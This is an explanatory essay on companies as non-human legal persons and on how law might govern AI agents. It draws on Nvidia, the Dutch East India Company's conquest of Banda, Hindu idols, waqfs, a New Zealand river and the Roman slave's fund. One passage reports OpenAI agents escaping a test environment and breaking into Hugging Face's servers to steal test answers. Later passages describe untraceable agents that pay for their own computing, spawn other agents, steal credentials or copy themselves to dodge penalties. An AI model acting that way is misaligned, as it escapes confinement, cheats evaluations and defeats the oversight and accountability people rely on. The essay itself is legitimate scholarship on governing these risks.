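# Capitalism without human participants: corporations as non-human agents and whether AI could run markets alone

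## What a company is in law, and what people do in a market economy

A company is an organisation that can own things, owe money and go to court in its own name, separately from the people who own it, run it or work for it. Nvidia, the American designer of AI chips, had $22.4 billion in cash on 26 July 2026 and owed lenders about $33.4 billion, according to the balance sheet it published a month later (Nvidia, 2026). On 12 November its co-founder and chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned. Five days later the company published quarterly results without him for the first time in its 33-year history. Nvidia reported net income of $65.3 billion for the quarter, and its commitments to suppliers stood at $390 billion, some of them for its 2030 financial year and beyond, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). On 23 November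 the directors voted to bring Huang back, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia reinstates Huang as CEO, shares surge*. The debt to lenders remained Nvidia's throughout, because the company is legally separate from whoever runs it.

Capitalism is an economic system in which private parties own most of the productive property and firms produce goods to sell at a profit. Companies already own much of that property and make many of those sales. How much of such an economy needs people depends first on what a company is and what people do for it, but also on what machines can do.

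### Separate property and limited liability

Lawyers call a company a legal person, which means anything the law allows to hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued in its own name. Human beings are legal persons too, and are called natural persons where the difference matters. Baeyaert (2025), in *Beyond Personhood*, describes legal personhood as a capacity to bear rights and duties, which courts and legislatures have extended for practical reasons and not in recognition of moral worth. Armour, Hansmann and colleagues (2017), in *Foundations of Corporate Law*, treat the phrase as a convenient label for a set of rules that set the company's property apart, determine who may commit it to a contract, and let it sue and be sued without anyone having to name its individual owners. They see no functional reason to infer anything more from the label, such as civil rights for companies.

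For example, suppose Ruth and Carl set up a company to run a bakery. Ruth puts in 60,000 and Carl 40,000, and they become its shareholders, with 60% and 40% of the shares. The company borrows 100,000 from a bank and buys ovens on credit for 50,000. It now has 100,000 in capital, 150,000 in debts and property worth 250,000.

That property belongs to the company. Ruth cannot take an oven home, even though she supplied most of the capital. If Carl runs up gambling debts, his personal creditors cannot seize the flour or force a sale of the ovens to collect his share, and the bakery's own creditors have first claim on its assets. Armour and colleagues call this protection entity shielding. Ruth and Carl could not easily have created it by private agreement, because a promise from Carl alone would not bind his personal lenders. He would have had to persuade everyone who might ever lend to him to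 let the bakery's creditors be paid first from its assets.

Limited liability works in the opposite direction, protecting the owners from the company's lenders. Owners lose what they put into a company but do not owe its other debts. Suppose the bakery fails and its property sells for 90,000. If the bank and the oven supplier rank equally, each recovers 60 per cent of what it is owed, which is 60,000 for the bank and 30,000 for the supplier. Ruth and Carl lose their 100,000 but owe nothing more, so the lenders lose the remaining 60,000. If Ruth and Carl had traded as ordinary partners, the lenders could have pursued them for that sum, and could usually have taken all of it from whichever of them had money.

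If the bakery does well and its property fetches 300,000, the creditors still receive 150,000. The other 150,000 goes to the shareholders, 90,000 to Ruth and 60,000 to Carl. Shareholders are called residual claimants because they are entitled to whatever is left after the business has paid everyone else. If the property fetches V and the debt is D, creditors receive the smaller of V and D, and shareholders receive V − D, or nothing if D is larger. In Nvidia's July accounts, subtracting liabilities of $91.3 billion from assets of $320.3 billion likewise leaves $229.0 billion in shareholders' equity.

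Limited liability also reduces what an owner has to do. Armour and colleagues point out that a shareholder who could lose a house over a firm's debts would want to help run it. Nobody could do that for fifty firms. Because limited liability caps the loss, a person can hold small stakes in many companies without monitoring any of them. Owning may therefore already require less of people than anything else they do in a market economy.

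The rule is harder to defend when the person who loses money never chose to deal with the company. Suppose the bakery's van knocks down a cyclist, a court awards the cyclist 150,000 in damages, and the bakery has no insurance. If the bakery then fails as before, it owes 300,000 in total and has property worth 90,000. Everyone recovers 30 per cent of what they are owed, so the cyclist gets 45,000. The bank could have charged more interest to cover this risk or asked Ruth for a personal guarantee, but the cyclist could do neither. Armour and colleagues therefore defend limited liability only where creditors have contracts with the company, and they doubt that it is socially valuable when applied to injured outsiders.

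Courts can set limited liability aside and treat a company's debts or duties as those of the people behind it, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. Judges rarely do this, and mostly when the people in control have done something wrong. For instance, a director might promise not to compete with a firm, then leave and set up a new company that competes with it. A court is likely to call the new company a sham and hold the director to the promise. The remedy works only if there is somebody behind the company whom a court can reach.

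### Directors and other officeholders

A company can sign documents and attend hearings only through someone else. Usually, the shareholders elect a board of directors, which hires the senior managers, approves their larger decisions and checks the results. The managers propose decisions and carry them out. Armour and colleagues explain this division partly by cost, since a firm with thousands of constantly changing shareholders could not inform them all and ask for their consent every time it wanted to buy a building. Boards normally have several members so that they can watch one another, though many legal systems let a small company have only one director. Ruth could be both the bakery's only director and its manager.

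Many large American companies are incorporated in the state of Delaware. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* provisions, a board manages the company's business or directs those who do, unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. The provisions also require every director to be a natural person. Daeenabi, in the *Hastings Law Journal*, describes this requirement as a feature of American corporate laws generally and argues for relaxing it so that a company could choose to have AI directors alongside human ones.

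Directors and chief executives are officeholders: humans who act for a non-human legal person and can be questioned, punished or replaced. At Nvidia in November, for example, an interim chief executive took over within days, and the company's independent investigation continued after Huang came back, Hürriyet Daily News reported. Baeyaert bases much of the contrast between companies and AI systems on people in such positions. A company is artificial, but shareholders, directors and officers control it, and courts can hold them to account. An AI system may produce results that even its developers did not foresee, and it has no such people to control it and answer for it unless somebody puts them in place.

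### Three meanings of "agent"

Much confusion in this subject comes from the word "agent." In philosophy, an agent is something that acts on goals and beliefs. Ruth is an agent in this sense when she orders extra flour on Thursday because she wants to sell more bread and believes Saturday will be busy.

In law, an agent, or more clearly a "legal agent", is someone who acts for another person and can bind that person by doing so. If Ruth sends an assistant to buy flour, the assistant is a legal agent and the bakery must pay. The bakery may have to pay even if the assistant bought more than Ruth allowed, because the law can protect sellers who relied on the assistant's apparent authority. Economists borrowed the legal word for "agency problems", the conflicts that arise when one party's welfare depends on another's actions. Armour and colleagues build their account of company law around three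 such conflicts: between managers and shareholders, between controlling shareholders and other shareholders, and between shareholders and the company's creditors and employees.

In software, an AI agent is a system that takes actions toward a goal without needing approval for each step. Such systems now book travel, write and run code, move money and even run a cafe, according to *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), by the legal scholars Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein.

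Suppose that Ruth tells a program to keep the bakery supplied with flour as cheaply as it can, and leaves it to choose the suppliers, bargain and pay. The program is an AI agent. It is also an agent in the philosopher's sense if it has goals and beliefs. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib come close to saying that it is, since they hold that AI agents have goals, sometimes ones the user never intended, and that the law could steer them by making those goals harder to reach after bad behaviour. But the program has less standing in law than the assistant. It cannot hold property, make contracts or be sued, so an unpaid miller has a claim against the bakery but not the software.

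A company is undoubtedly a legal person and acts through legal agents every day, but scholars dispute whether it has goals of its own. Some hold that organisations at least have dynamics of their own, as in *How Organizations Shape Corporate Law* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

### Owner, manager, worker, buyer, and the one who answers

Five roles that people fill in a market economy bear on whether it could run without people. In a very small firm, one person may fill all five.

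Armour and colleagues define a firm's owners as those who have both the right to control it and the right to receive its net earnings. In an ordinary company, both rights come with the shares. In a cooperative, they go to the people who supply the firm or buy from it. In a nonprofit, no one may hold both, so Armour and colleagues conclude that it has no owners. Firms without owners are therefore ordinary in law, with directors who make the decisions and often employees who do the work.

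The manager decides what the firm does, whether from a seat on the board or from behind the counter. The worker carries out those decisions for a wage, which the firm owes in good months and bad. The bakery must pay an employed baker before its owner can claim what is left after the firm's other obligations, and the baker's wage does not grow when more is left.

A market needs buyers who want the product and have the money for it, though economists often write as if they can be taken for granted. At the bakery, the buyer is a person at the counter. At Nvidia, about 93 per cent of the latest quarter's sales went to data centres, according to Tom's Hardware, and those customers are cloud providers and other enterprises. They may rent the chips to another firm, which may sell a service to a third, so a company that sells nothing directly to humans can still depend on human buyers several steps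 away. It can likewise depend on human shareholders several steps away, because many shareholders are themselves companies or funds.

Answering for harm involves several tasks. After the accident with the van, the cyclist wants money, which comes first from the bakery's property. The driver may also be personally liable. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib give the example of a rogue employee of Walmart, the American supermarket chain. The law holds the employee liable, and not necessarily the shareholders, because the employee knew the plan and could have chosen not to carry it out. Somebody also has to explain what happened, and a director who explains badly may lose the post. None of this requires whatever caused the damage to be a legal person. Baeyaert stresses that a court can make someone pay without fault (strict liability) or make an employer pay for an employee's actions (vicarious liability),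 and that the law can extend such rules to AI systems without giving them legal status.

### Which roles are empty

"Capitalism without humans" can mean different things, depending on which of these roles nobody fills. If Ruth and Carl replace their bakers with machines that cost less than the wages did, and sales hold up, the firm has no workers and its two owners, as residual claimants, keep the savings. If they turn the bakery into a nonprofit, it has no owners, but people still eat the bread. The A-corp, or algorithmic corporation, that Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose would have human owners and AI systems in charge. Argentina's bill for automated companies and Delaware's draft Artificial Intelligence Company, both from 2026, would also remove people from some roles but not others. A closed loop, a set of firms that supply one another and sell nothing to humans, has no human buyers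 but could in principle still make its shareholders rich on paper.

| What the phrase may mean | Owner | Manager | Worker | Buyer | Who answers for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company with no employees | People | People | Nobody | People | The company and its directors |
| A company that AI systems run for shareholders | People | No human | No human | People | The company's property; which humans, if any, is open |
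| A company with no owners | Nobody | People | People | People | The company and its directors |
| A closed loop of firms | People or nobody | People or AI systems | People or machines | No human | Depends on who runs the firms |
| An economy with no people in it | No human | No human | No human | No human | No human |

The last row is a far stronger claim than the first, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. A shop that runs without staff tells us little about whether production could go on with nobody to consume it. Five questions separate the cases:

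1. Who owns? Somebody may be able to sell the business or close it, and somebody may receive what is left after the bills. They need not be the same person, and either may turn out to be another company.
2. Who decides? This covers who can commit the firm to a contract and also whether anyone can overrule that decision afterwards.
3. Who works? The count should include people who step in when the machines fail, even if another firm employs them.
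4. Who buys? Where the customer is a company, one has to follow the sales onward until a human being pays or the chain closes on itself.
5. Who answers when something goes wrong? An injured person needs property within reach of a court, and the court may need a human being whom it can question, punish or remove from office.

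## The Dutch East India Company

The Dutch East India Company, or VOC after its Dutch initials, traded between Europe and Asia from 1602 until the end of the eighteenth century. In that time it fitted out about 4,700 ships, which carried nearly a million people east, according to the Nationaal Archief's *Introduction to the Archives of the Verenigde Oostindische Compagnie*. The VOC was one of the first businesses to combine most of the features that company law now provides by default, and it used them to conquer people as well as to trade. It kept soldiers, appointed judges and governed territory. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari have both cited this history in the debate over automated companies.

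### The charter of 1602

Dutch merchants had been sending separate expeditions to Asia since 1595, and competition between them was reducing their profits. The Dutch Republic was also at war with the king of Spain and Portugal, and its leaders wanted one company strong enough to fight him in Asia. The States General, the assembly of the Republic's provinces, pushed the merchants to merge and chartered the new company on 20 March 1602. The charter barred anyone else from sailing from the Republic to Asia for 21 years, under penalty of losing their ship and cargo.

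The company's charter allowed any resident of the Republic to invest as little or as much as they chose (Reynders and Gerritsen, 2009, *A Translation of the Charter of the Dutch East India Company*). Six local branches, called chambers, fitted out the ships and sold the goods they brought back. A central board of seventeen directors, eight of them from Amsterdam, decided how many ships to send and where. If the directors could not agree on something important, the States General decided.

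The charter let the company's representatives make treaties with Asian rulers in the name of the States General. They could also build forts, appoint governors, keep armed forces and install judges, all of whom swore loyalty to both the state and the company. Many accounts, including *The Rise of the Company-State*, a commentary on the founding documents, add a power to wage war. The translation by Reynders and Gerritsen contains no clause that explicitly grants this power, although one clause sets out how to divide captured ships after a fight with the Spanish or Portuguese. Even so, by 1609 the directors were spending more than 400,000 guilders a year on war.

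### Capital that investors could not take back

Investors put in about 6.4 million guilders, and nobody meant the money to stay in the company permanently. The sales from one fleet were supposed to pay for the next (Gelderblom, de Jong and Jonker, *The Formative Years of the Modern Corporation*, 2012). In 1612 the directors were to open the books, wind up the business and return what was left to the shareholders, who could then choose whether to invest in a successor.

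Forts and garrisons did not fit this plan, because they cost money for years before they earned any. Cornelis Matelieff, a fleet commander who came home in 1608, saw that existing shareholders had no reason to pay for forts that would mainly benefit whoever invested after 1612, and that new investors would stay away from a successor company without a secure position in Asia. He advised the States General to ignore the liquidation, and in July 1612 it allowed the company to do so.

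The directors declared dividends of 162.5 per cent, equal to a shareholder's original stake plus ten years' interest at 6.25 per cent. They did not have the cash, so they offered much of the dividend in mace and nutmeg. A shareholder who had put in 1,000 guilders and refused the spices was promised 575 guilders in 1612, 425 in 1613 and a final 625, in cash or nutmeg, in 1616. The company kept all shareholders' original capital for the rest of its existence, so a shareholder who wanted to leave had to find somebody to buy the share.

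Shareholders had limited liability from the beginning. The directors did not, although according to the Nationaal Archief introduction, the charter freed them from the company's debts. Gelderblom and colleagues once read the charter that way too, but changed their minds because of surviving bonds in which directors pledged their own persons and goods. Other evidence supports their revised view. When the Zeeland chamber fell behind with import duties in 1611, the provincial government threatened its directors with prison, when it could have seized the chamber's property instead. In 1617 the directors signed a contract to share liability for future debts among themselves, and their successors had to sign it as well. They would have had no reason to do this if they had thought the company itself could owe the money.

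By March 1623 the debts had passed 8 million guilders, enough to bankrupt all the directors. The Zeeland chamber had already begun to issue bonds signed by its bookkeepers, without the usual personal pledge. In October 1623 the Amsterdam directors rejected any claim on the people who had signed such bonds and decided that future bonds would expressly rule out such claims. A 1621 court judgment that held the company, not its directors, liable for losses caused by fraudulent clerks may have encouraged them. The VOC thus became a full legal person over about twenty years, mainly because its directors kept running out of money. The English East India Company, founded in 1600, adopted similar features only in the 1650s.

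### Batavia and the Banda Islands

Jan Pieterszoon Coen, who became governor-general in 1618, had been asking for a permanent base in Asia since 1614. The board turned down his first plan but later agreed to send more silver to buy spices, partly in the hope that the extra sales would pay for his forces. In 1619 Coen captured Jacatra (now Jakarta), on Java, renamed it Batavia and made it the company's headquarters in Asia. Between December 1618 and December 1621 the directors sent out 66 ships worth almost 17 million guilders, more than two and a half times what the shareholders had originally invested.

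The Banda Islands, far to the east of Java, were then the only place where nutmeg grew. The Bandanese sold it to whoever came and relied on visiting traders for much of their food. According to *Of Nutmeg and Forts* (Dhont, 2022), a 1602 treaty gave the Dutch priority but no exclusive right. In 1609 the Dutch arrived with more than 1,900 men to build a fort, and Bandanese leaders killed the Dutch admiral and dozens of his men during negotiations. Dutch troops took the island of Ai in 1616, and a new treaty that year forbade the Bandanese to sell their spices to anyone but the company. *Treaties, Trade and Violence* reproduces the text and describes it as the company's standard template, under which local rulers received protection and sold it their harvests at a fixed price. The Bandanese kept trading with others.

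In 1621 Coen came with a large fleet and occupied the main island, Lonthor, within days. According to the Atlas of Mutual Heritage's *Banda Lontor*, his troops destroyed villages and hunted people who had fled to the mountains, where most deaths were from hunger and hardship. The Dutch deported around 800 people to Batavia. They also tortured and executed chiefs they suspected of a plot, 44 in the Atlas's account and 24 in others.

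Nobody knows how many people died. The figure often given in popular histories, that Coen's men killed 14,000 out of 15,000 Bandanese, relies on a population estimate by one Dutch eyewitness, as Dhont shows. It also counts people who were enslaved or who escaped as dead, because it subtracts only the survivors on the islands from that total. Coen himself put the dead on Lonthor, the main island, at about 2,500. The historian Hans Straver arrives at a similar number for deaths from famine and disease there, out of a population of 4,500 to 5,000, with another 1,700 people enslaved. Van Pagee (2024), in *Preface of the Indonesian translation of Banda*, rejects the figure of 14,000 killed across the archipelago. Descendants told her that their ancestors had left in an organised migration before the conquest, and their community still lives on the Kei Islands. Their testimony establishes that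 a substantial group survived, but not how many. A death toll in the low thousands on Lonthor looks well supported, but the evidence does not seem to support a much more precise figure. Some scholars call the campaign a genocide, a judgment that does not depend on the highest figure.

The company still needed people to pick the nutmeg. It divided the land into plots of about 25 "souls", where a soul was as much land as one slave could work, and gave most of the plots to its retired employees. In 1621 the Dutch sent 307 Bandanese women and children back to Lonthor to be sold as slaves. By 1638 about 560 of the original inhabitants were living on the islands again, and fewer than half of them were free.

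### What restrained the company

In 1609 Isaac Le Maire, a shareholder and former director, complained that skipping the liquidation would be illegal and unfair to investors. The directors responded by announcing dividends, but still skipped the liquidation. In 1621 and 1622 other shareholders published pamphlets urging the States General not to renew the charter until the company had published its accounts. They won a few concessions in the new charter, which let large shareholders help nominate directors, inspect the accounts and advise the board. It also limited directors to three-year terms, but they soon ignored this and usually stayed until they died. The directors obstructed the committee that was supposed to prepare the accounts, and its members gave up after several years.

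The directors had reason to resist the shareholders. Until 1647 they earned a percentage of what the company spent on outgoing fleets as well as of what it made on returning cargoes, so they earned more as the business grew, even when shareholders got poor returns. Armour and colleagues would call this an agency problem. But the shareholders were complaining about dividends, secrecy and directors enriching themselves. Even if they had won on every point, the Bandanese would have gained no rights. They might have benefited by accident, since investors who had got their money back in 1612 would probably not have paid for Coen's fleets.

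The state had more power over the company than the shareholders did, because it could refuse to renew the charter. It used renewals mostly to bargain. Towns and provinces asked for seats among the directors, and in wartime the States General sometimes asked for money or naval help. According to the Nationaal Archief, doubts about the company's methods entered these discussions only late in the eighteenth century, and even then had little effect. The state was also poorly placed to supervise the company neutrally, because it had wanted a weapon against Spain and had invested the company's licence fee in the business.

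Distance weakened everyone's control. One exceptionally quick round trip in the early years took 476 days, so directors in Amsterdam were usually answering questions asked long before. When they appointed senior officials, they often just confirmed a choice already made in Asia. To keep up, a committee of directors sometimes spent three months reading the letters from Batavia and drafting replies. Their orders could still constrain officials in Asia. After the Dutch and English governments made peace in 1619, the directors told Coen to stop fighting the English and to let them have a third of the spices. He protested angrily but conceded that a servant had no business judging his master's actions.

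Lack of money restrained the company more reliably than any of these. In 1608 and 1609 it could afford to send only three small ships. In the eighteenth century its Asian business lost money every year, and it depended on sales in Europe to cover the losses. When war with Britain broke out in 1780, the return fleets stopped coming and lenders lost confidence. The company survived on government support until 1796, when the new Batavian Republic removed the directors and took over management. The state revoked the charter on 1 January 1800.

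The English company in Bengal went further as a government and ended in a similar way. Its first charter gave it no explicit power to make war, but its troops defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey in 1757. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring provinces, so it could raise money from people who bought nothing from it. It kept collecting taxes through a famine in 1769–70 that killed at least a million people and by some estimates many more. Despite this revenue, it ran short of cash in 1772 and asked the British government for a loan. Parliament tightened its supervision of the company in 1773 and 1784. It also tried a former governor-general, Warren Hastings, for his conduct in India and acquitted him after seven years. Coen never faced such a trial. The Crown took over the company's territories in 1858.

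### What carries over to a company run by AI

Humans made every important decision in this history, and many of them are named in the records. The VOC is therefore evidence of what a profit-seeking legal person can do with human officeholders, but not of what it would do without them. It also does not show that the company form caused the violence. Coen was convinced that God was on his side, the Dutch state wanted a war, and the Portuguese had built an armed trading empire in Asia under their crown a century earlier. The corporate form's narrower contribution was to let a small group of directors commit other people's money to a project lasting decades, with no date on which the owners could take it back.

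Permanent capital, transferable shares and limited liability would carry over to a company run by AI, because they do not depend on whether a person or a program manages the business. Shareholders would still have little control, and the problem of distance might remain in another form. An AI manager could report to its shareholders instantly and still make thousands of decisions before any of them had read the first report.

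The Dutch state, for its own reasons, granted the VOC its monopoly, its judges and its right to keep soldiers. Ordinary incorporation would not give an AI-run company such powers, so it would need a government that granted them or was too weak to stop it from taking them. It would also need far fewer people than the VOC, which depended on sailors, soldiers, clerks and slaves. Those people could desert, steal, rebel or write home, and a company that replaced them with machines would avoid those problems. Human buyers were harder to do without. The VOC controlled nearly all the world's nutmeg after 1621, but Europeans would eat only so much spice, and unsold stocks piled up while the company's debts grew.

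The evidence is mixed on whether human officeholders made the company accountable. As long as directors could go to prison for the company's debts, they borrowed cautiously and took on large loans only after agreeing to share the risk. Personal liability worked because the creditors were Dutch and had courts to turn to, which the Bandanese did not. The directors could have questioned Coen, dismissed him or handed him over for trial, but he went home in 1623, became head of the company's chamber in Hoorn, and was governor-general again by 1627.

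## Idols, endowments, rivers and the Roman slave's fund

Like companies, some idols and rivers are legal persons that depend on people to act for them. In India a Hindu idol can own a temple, and in New Zealand a river can go to court. Because neither can read a contract, a person has to sign for it, and someone else may have to object if that person cheats. AI agents, by contrast, can read and carry out contracts but have no legal standing, which makes their position closer to that of a slave who ran a business in ancient Rome.

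### Legal persons that cannot act

The Mullicks of Calcutta worshipped an idol that an ancestor, Mutty Lal Mullick, had installed, and a deed of 1888 put real estate in trust for it. Three brothers later took year-long turns at its worship, each serving as its shebait, or manager, during his turn. They quarrelled over where the idol should be kept, and the dispute reached the Privy Council in London, then the final court of appeal for India.

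In *Pramatha Nath Mullick v. Pradyumna Kumar Mullick* (1925), the Privy Council called the idol a "juristic entity" that could sue and be sued. It compared the idol's manager to the manager of an infant heir's estate, who can rent out the child's land and pay the bills but does not own the estate.

The judges also held that the idol's own will about its location deserved respect. But each brother had a stake in what that will was, so none could be trusted to report it. The Privy Council therefore sent the case back to the High Court to appoint a disinterested "next friend" for the idol and draw up a scheme for its worship, according to a summary by Tax Management India. A next friend conducts a lawsuit for somebody who cannot, usually a child, and Indian courts regard an idol as a child who never grows up, as Indian History Collective's *Temples Deities and the Law* explains. A later Indian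 judgment, published by Indian Kanoon, applied the same reasoning to a manager accused of wrongdoing, who was unlikely to sue himself, so an idol can have one human to run its affairs and another to challenge how they are run.

An idol may also go a long time without either. In 1988 the Indian government represented the god Shiva in a British court to recover a statue from Pathur. According to The Caravan's *False Idols*, one argument in the case was that an idol remains a juristic person however long it lies buried. The gap caused no harm, because a buried statue cannot borrow money or injure anyone.

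An Islamic endowment, or waqf, begins when an owner permanently gives up property, such as a row of shops, and directs the income to a purpose, such as a school. A trustee called a mutawalli rents out the shops and uses the income to pay the teachers. The mutawalli normally cannot sell the shops, and a judge can dismiss one who steals. Jurists disagreed about who owned the property, and many said God did. Classical Islamic law had no general category of legal person for the waqf, and none was needed because the mutawalli could make contracts and go to court on its behalf.

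A waqf is a full legal person in some modern legal systems and only resembles one in others. Egypt's Civil Code of 1948 lists waqfs among legal persons. In British India, the Privy Council refused in 1940 to extend its treatment of idols to a mosque in Lahore. It held that a mosque could not sue or be sued as an artificial person, but left open whether it might count as a legal person for some other purpose. The mutawalli's job is much the same either way, which suggests that the trustee matters more than the waqf's legal status.

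A 2017 New Zealand statute made the Whanganui River a legal person, Te Awa Tupua, and created an office for two people to act in its name. The statute followed more than a century of struggle by local Māori, who regard the river as an ancestor. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* that the law contains no claim that the river is conscious. The Crown nominates one of the two people, and the Māori tribes with interests in the river nominate the other. Both must act in the river's interests, which include its ownership of the parts of the riverbed that the statute transferred from the Crown.

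### Rajagopalan's argument from officeholders

Shruti Rajagopalan, a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, builds a general argument on such cases in a 2026 article, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*. The article goes back to the Roman universitas, a body such as a town that could hold property separately from its members. She argues that for two thousand years, non-human legal persons have worked through human officeholders whom the law can locate, question, prosecute and replace. AI agents reverse this arrangement because they act in practice but have no legal status, and sometimes no identifiable human is responsible for them.

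*Law-Following AI* similarly says that the law regulates both states and companies by regulating the humans through whom they act. Jain argues in *Can Indian company law accommodate AI directors?* that Indian company law depends on finding a natural person's state of mind and holding that person to account. The historical claim fits the idol, the waqf and the river. It also fits the Dutch East India Company, but the directors there chose not to put Coen on trial although they could have, which shows that officeholders are held to account only when someone with power over them is willing to do it.

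Rajagopalan divides AI agents into three groups, according to who built and deployed them. In the first, one firm did both. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Pearson and the economist Tyler Cowen observe in their essay *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* that Hugging Face would have known whom to sue. In the second group, the developer and the deployer are different but known, as when Ruth's bakery uses another firm's program to buy flour. In the third, nobody can identify the developer or the deployer.

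The third group causes the problems. An agent's creator may die or disappear while the agent keeps earning enough to pay for its own servers. Pearson and Cowen add that an agent's controller may be a shell company with no money, or that agents may launch other agents in a chain that nobody can trace back to a human. Some people release such agents deliberately, and platforms already exist to help them.

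Rajagopalan tests five kinds of liability against each group and finds that all five fail in the third. Each requires a different defendant: agency law requires a principal (the person on whose behalf the agent acted), products liability a maker or seller, enterprise liability a business that can bear the cost of the risks it creates, and negligence someone who was careless. Strict liability does not require fault, but a court must still have someone to hold liable. *The Phantom Agent* (2026) argues that courts can use existing agency rules to attribute an AI system's conduct to people, without making the system a legal person. That could work well in the first two groups, but it does not supply the principal missing from the third.

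Rajagopalan thinks making the agent itself a legal person would not help much either. The court would have a defendant to name in the lawsuit, but no representative to answer questions, no assets to pay damages and no way to make the agent stop. An idol has a representative and assets, and the court does not need a way to make it stop.

Her alternative borrows from the rules for aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and lorries. It has six layers: registration, identification, verification, financial responsibility, traceability throughout an agent's life, and suspension. Once registered, an agent would present its identifier to every website and trading partner it dealt with. Before the agent could hold money or make payments, the responsible party would have to show financial backing in proportion to what the agent was allowed to do. An unregistered agent would be like a ship with no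 nationality, which maritime law treats as suspect for that reason alone. Companies that sell computing power or process payments could refuse to serve it without having to find out who owned it.

Pearson and Cowen point out that some providers would ignore the rules, some agents would run on private hardware, and others would steal credentials. The system might therefore mostly catch agents that were already fairly law-abiding. Rajagopalan answers that each provider that complies makes it more expensive for agents to operate outside the system. Her proposal is more convincing as a way to prevent the third group from growing than as a way to compensate the people that group has already harmed.

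### Personhood in pieces

Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, agree that AI agents without owners are the hardest case, but they are willing to hold the agent itself accountable. They think of personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society assigns for practical reasons. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that property rights can be held separately, since somebody may have the right to use land but not to sell it. Likewise, a legislature could let an AI agent make contracts and subject it to penalties without giving it a vote or deciding whether it is conscious.

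Legal persons already differ in their rights and duties. Hindu deities can own property, owe money and take part in lawsuits, according to *Deities' Rights?* (Das Acevedo, 2023). In 2018 a lawyer told India's Supreme Court that a deity also had constitutional rights, as companies do in some countries. One of the judges, D. Y. Chandrachud, replied that a deity's rights under ordinary law did not imply constitutional ones. A bill in Ohio would deny AI every form of legal personhood, which would rule out giving it even some of these rights and duties, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*.

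Leibo and colleagues argue that a simpler rule, requiring every AI agent to have a human or corporate sponsor, would be insufficient because sponsors can die, hide behind shell companies, or deny that they controlled or foresaw what the agent did. They prefer to treat agents like ships, which a court can arrest when they cause damage and the owner is abroad or unknown. If nobody comes forward to defend the ship and pay the claim, the court sells it and gives the victim the money. A court could similarly seize an agent's funds or order its software shut down.

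They admit an agent is harder to track than a ship, because it can copy itself and come back under a new name. They therefore want agents to register, to put up money they would lose if they misbehaved, and to show credentials before using the large AI models they run on. Other agents would refuse to deal with one that had lost its registration, much as medieval courts withdrew legal protection from outlaws.

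These measures overlap heavily with Rajagopalan's. The two proposals differ mainly over an agent that has money, has caused harm and has no human behind it. Leibo and colleagues would let the victim sue the agent. Rajagopalan would make it impossible for the agent to do business lawfully until a responsible human was on record. The ship example gives Leibo and colleagues less support than they suggest, because arresting a ship works mainly by giving the court control of something valuable. Personhood will not help the victim if the court cannot reach the agent's money. If the court can reach it, a rule allowing it to seize ownerless funds might compensate the victim without making the agent a person.

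### The slave's fund

A Roman slave could be a skilled trader but could not own anything or be sued for a debt. Masters still did business through slaves by allowing some of them a peculium, a separate fund that the slave managed and the master legally owned.

Suppose a master lets Stichus, a slave, run a wine shop. Stichus buys wine on credit for 16,000 sesterces and fails to pay. The fund is worth 10,000 at the time, so the merchant can recover only that much by suing the master. The merchant loses the other 6,000, and the master's house and farm are safe. The cap protects the master much as limited liability protected Ruth and Carl.

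Ruth and Carl, as shareholders, were paid last, but the master could deduct what Stichus owed him before the merchant was paid. If Stichus owed him 3,000, that left 7,000 for the merchant.

But the cap did not always apply. A master who had authorised the purchase, or had appointed Stichus to manage the shop for him, owed the full 16,000. A master who merely knew that Stichus was trading with the fund could lose the right to be paid first. He and the merchant would then share the 10,000 in proportion to their claims, and the merchant would get about 8,420. Masters therefore had a financial reason not to watch their slaves too closely. Owners of AI agents could have the same incentive if their liability depended on how closely they supervised the agents.

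| | Who owns the property | Who decides | Who answers when something goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindu idol | The idol | Its manager | The idol's property; the manager for misconduct |
| Waqf | God, or the waqf itself, depending on the law | The mutawalli | The endowment's property; the mutawalli for misconduct |
| Whanganui River | The river, for its part of the riverbed | Two representatives | The river's property; the representatives for misconduct |
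| Slave's fund | The master | The slave, in daily business | The master, usually up to the value of the fund for debts |
| AI agent with no known human behind it | Unclear | The agent | Nobody, unless a court can reach its funds |

People do the work in the first four cases, and people buy the wine and rent the shops. The slave's fund differs because the one making the decisions has no legal standing. Ruth's flour-buying program also makes decisions without legal standing. Leibo and colleagues therefore suggest a "digital peculium", which would be money set aside or insurance to cover the damage an agent might do. The minimum capital in Delaware's draft law has a similar purpose.

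The fund suits debts better than accidents, because a stranger harmed by an agent, like the cyclist hit by the bakery's van, never agreed to the cap. Roman law did not cap a stranger's claim at the value of the fund. If Stichus damaged a neighbour's property, the master had to pay for the damage or hand Stichus over to the neighbour. Handing over a program would be worth little to a victim if the owner could keep a copy.

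A fixed fund also does little to discourage rare disasters. Suppose an agent can earn 3,000 from an action with a 1 per cent chance of causing 1 million in damage. The expected damage is 10,000, so the agent should not go ahead. But if it can lose only a fund of 10,000, its own expected loss is 100, and it comes out 2,900 ahead on average. The fund would have to exceed 300,000 to deter it. Pearson and Cowen call this the judgment-proof problem, after work by the economist Steven Shavell. They also warn that requiring very large funds would push agents into places that did not require them.

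The calculation assumes that the agent cares about losing the money. A slave often did, because masters sometimes let slaves buy their freedom with money from the fund. Rajagopalan doubts that the law can work on AI in this way and thinks only humans respond to the incentives it creates. Pearson and Cowen are less sure of this, since any agent that wants to keep running must pay for computing power. They worry more that the thing that pays may not be the thing that decided. Unlike Stichus, who had one body and one memory, a software agent may be a short script that calls on several models, and it could abandon a fined account and carry on with another.

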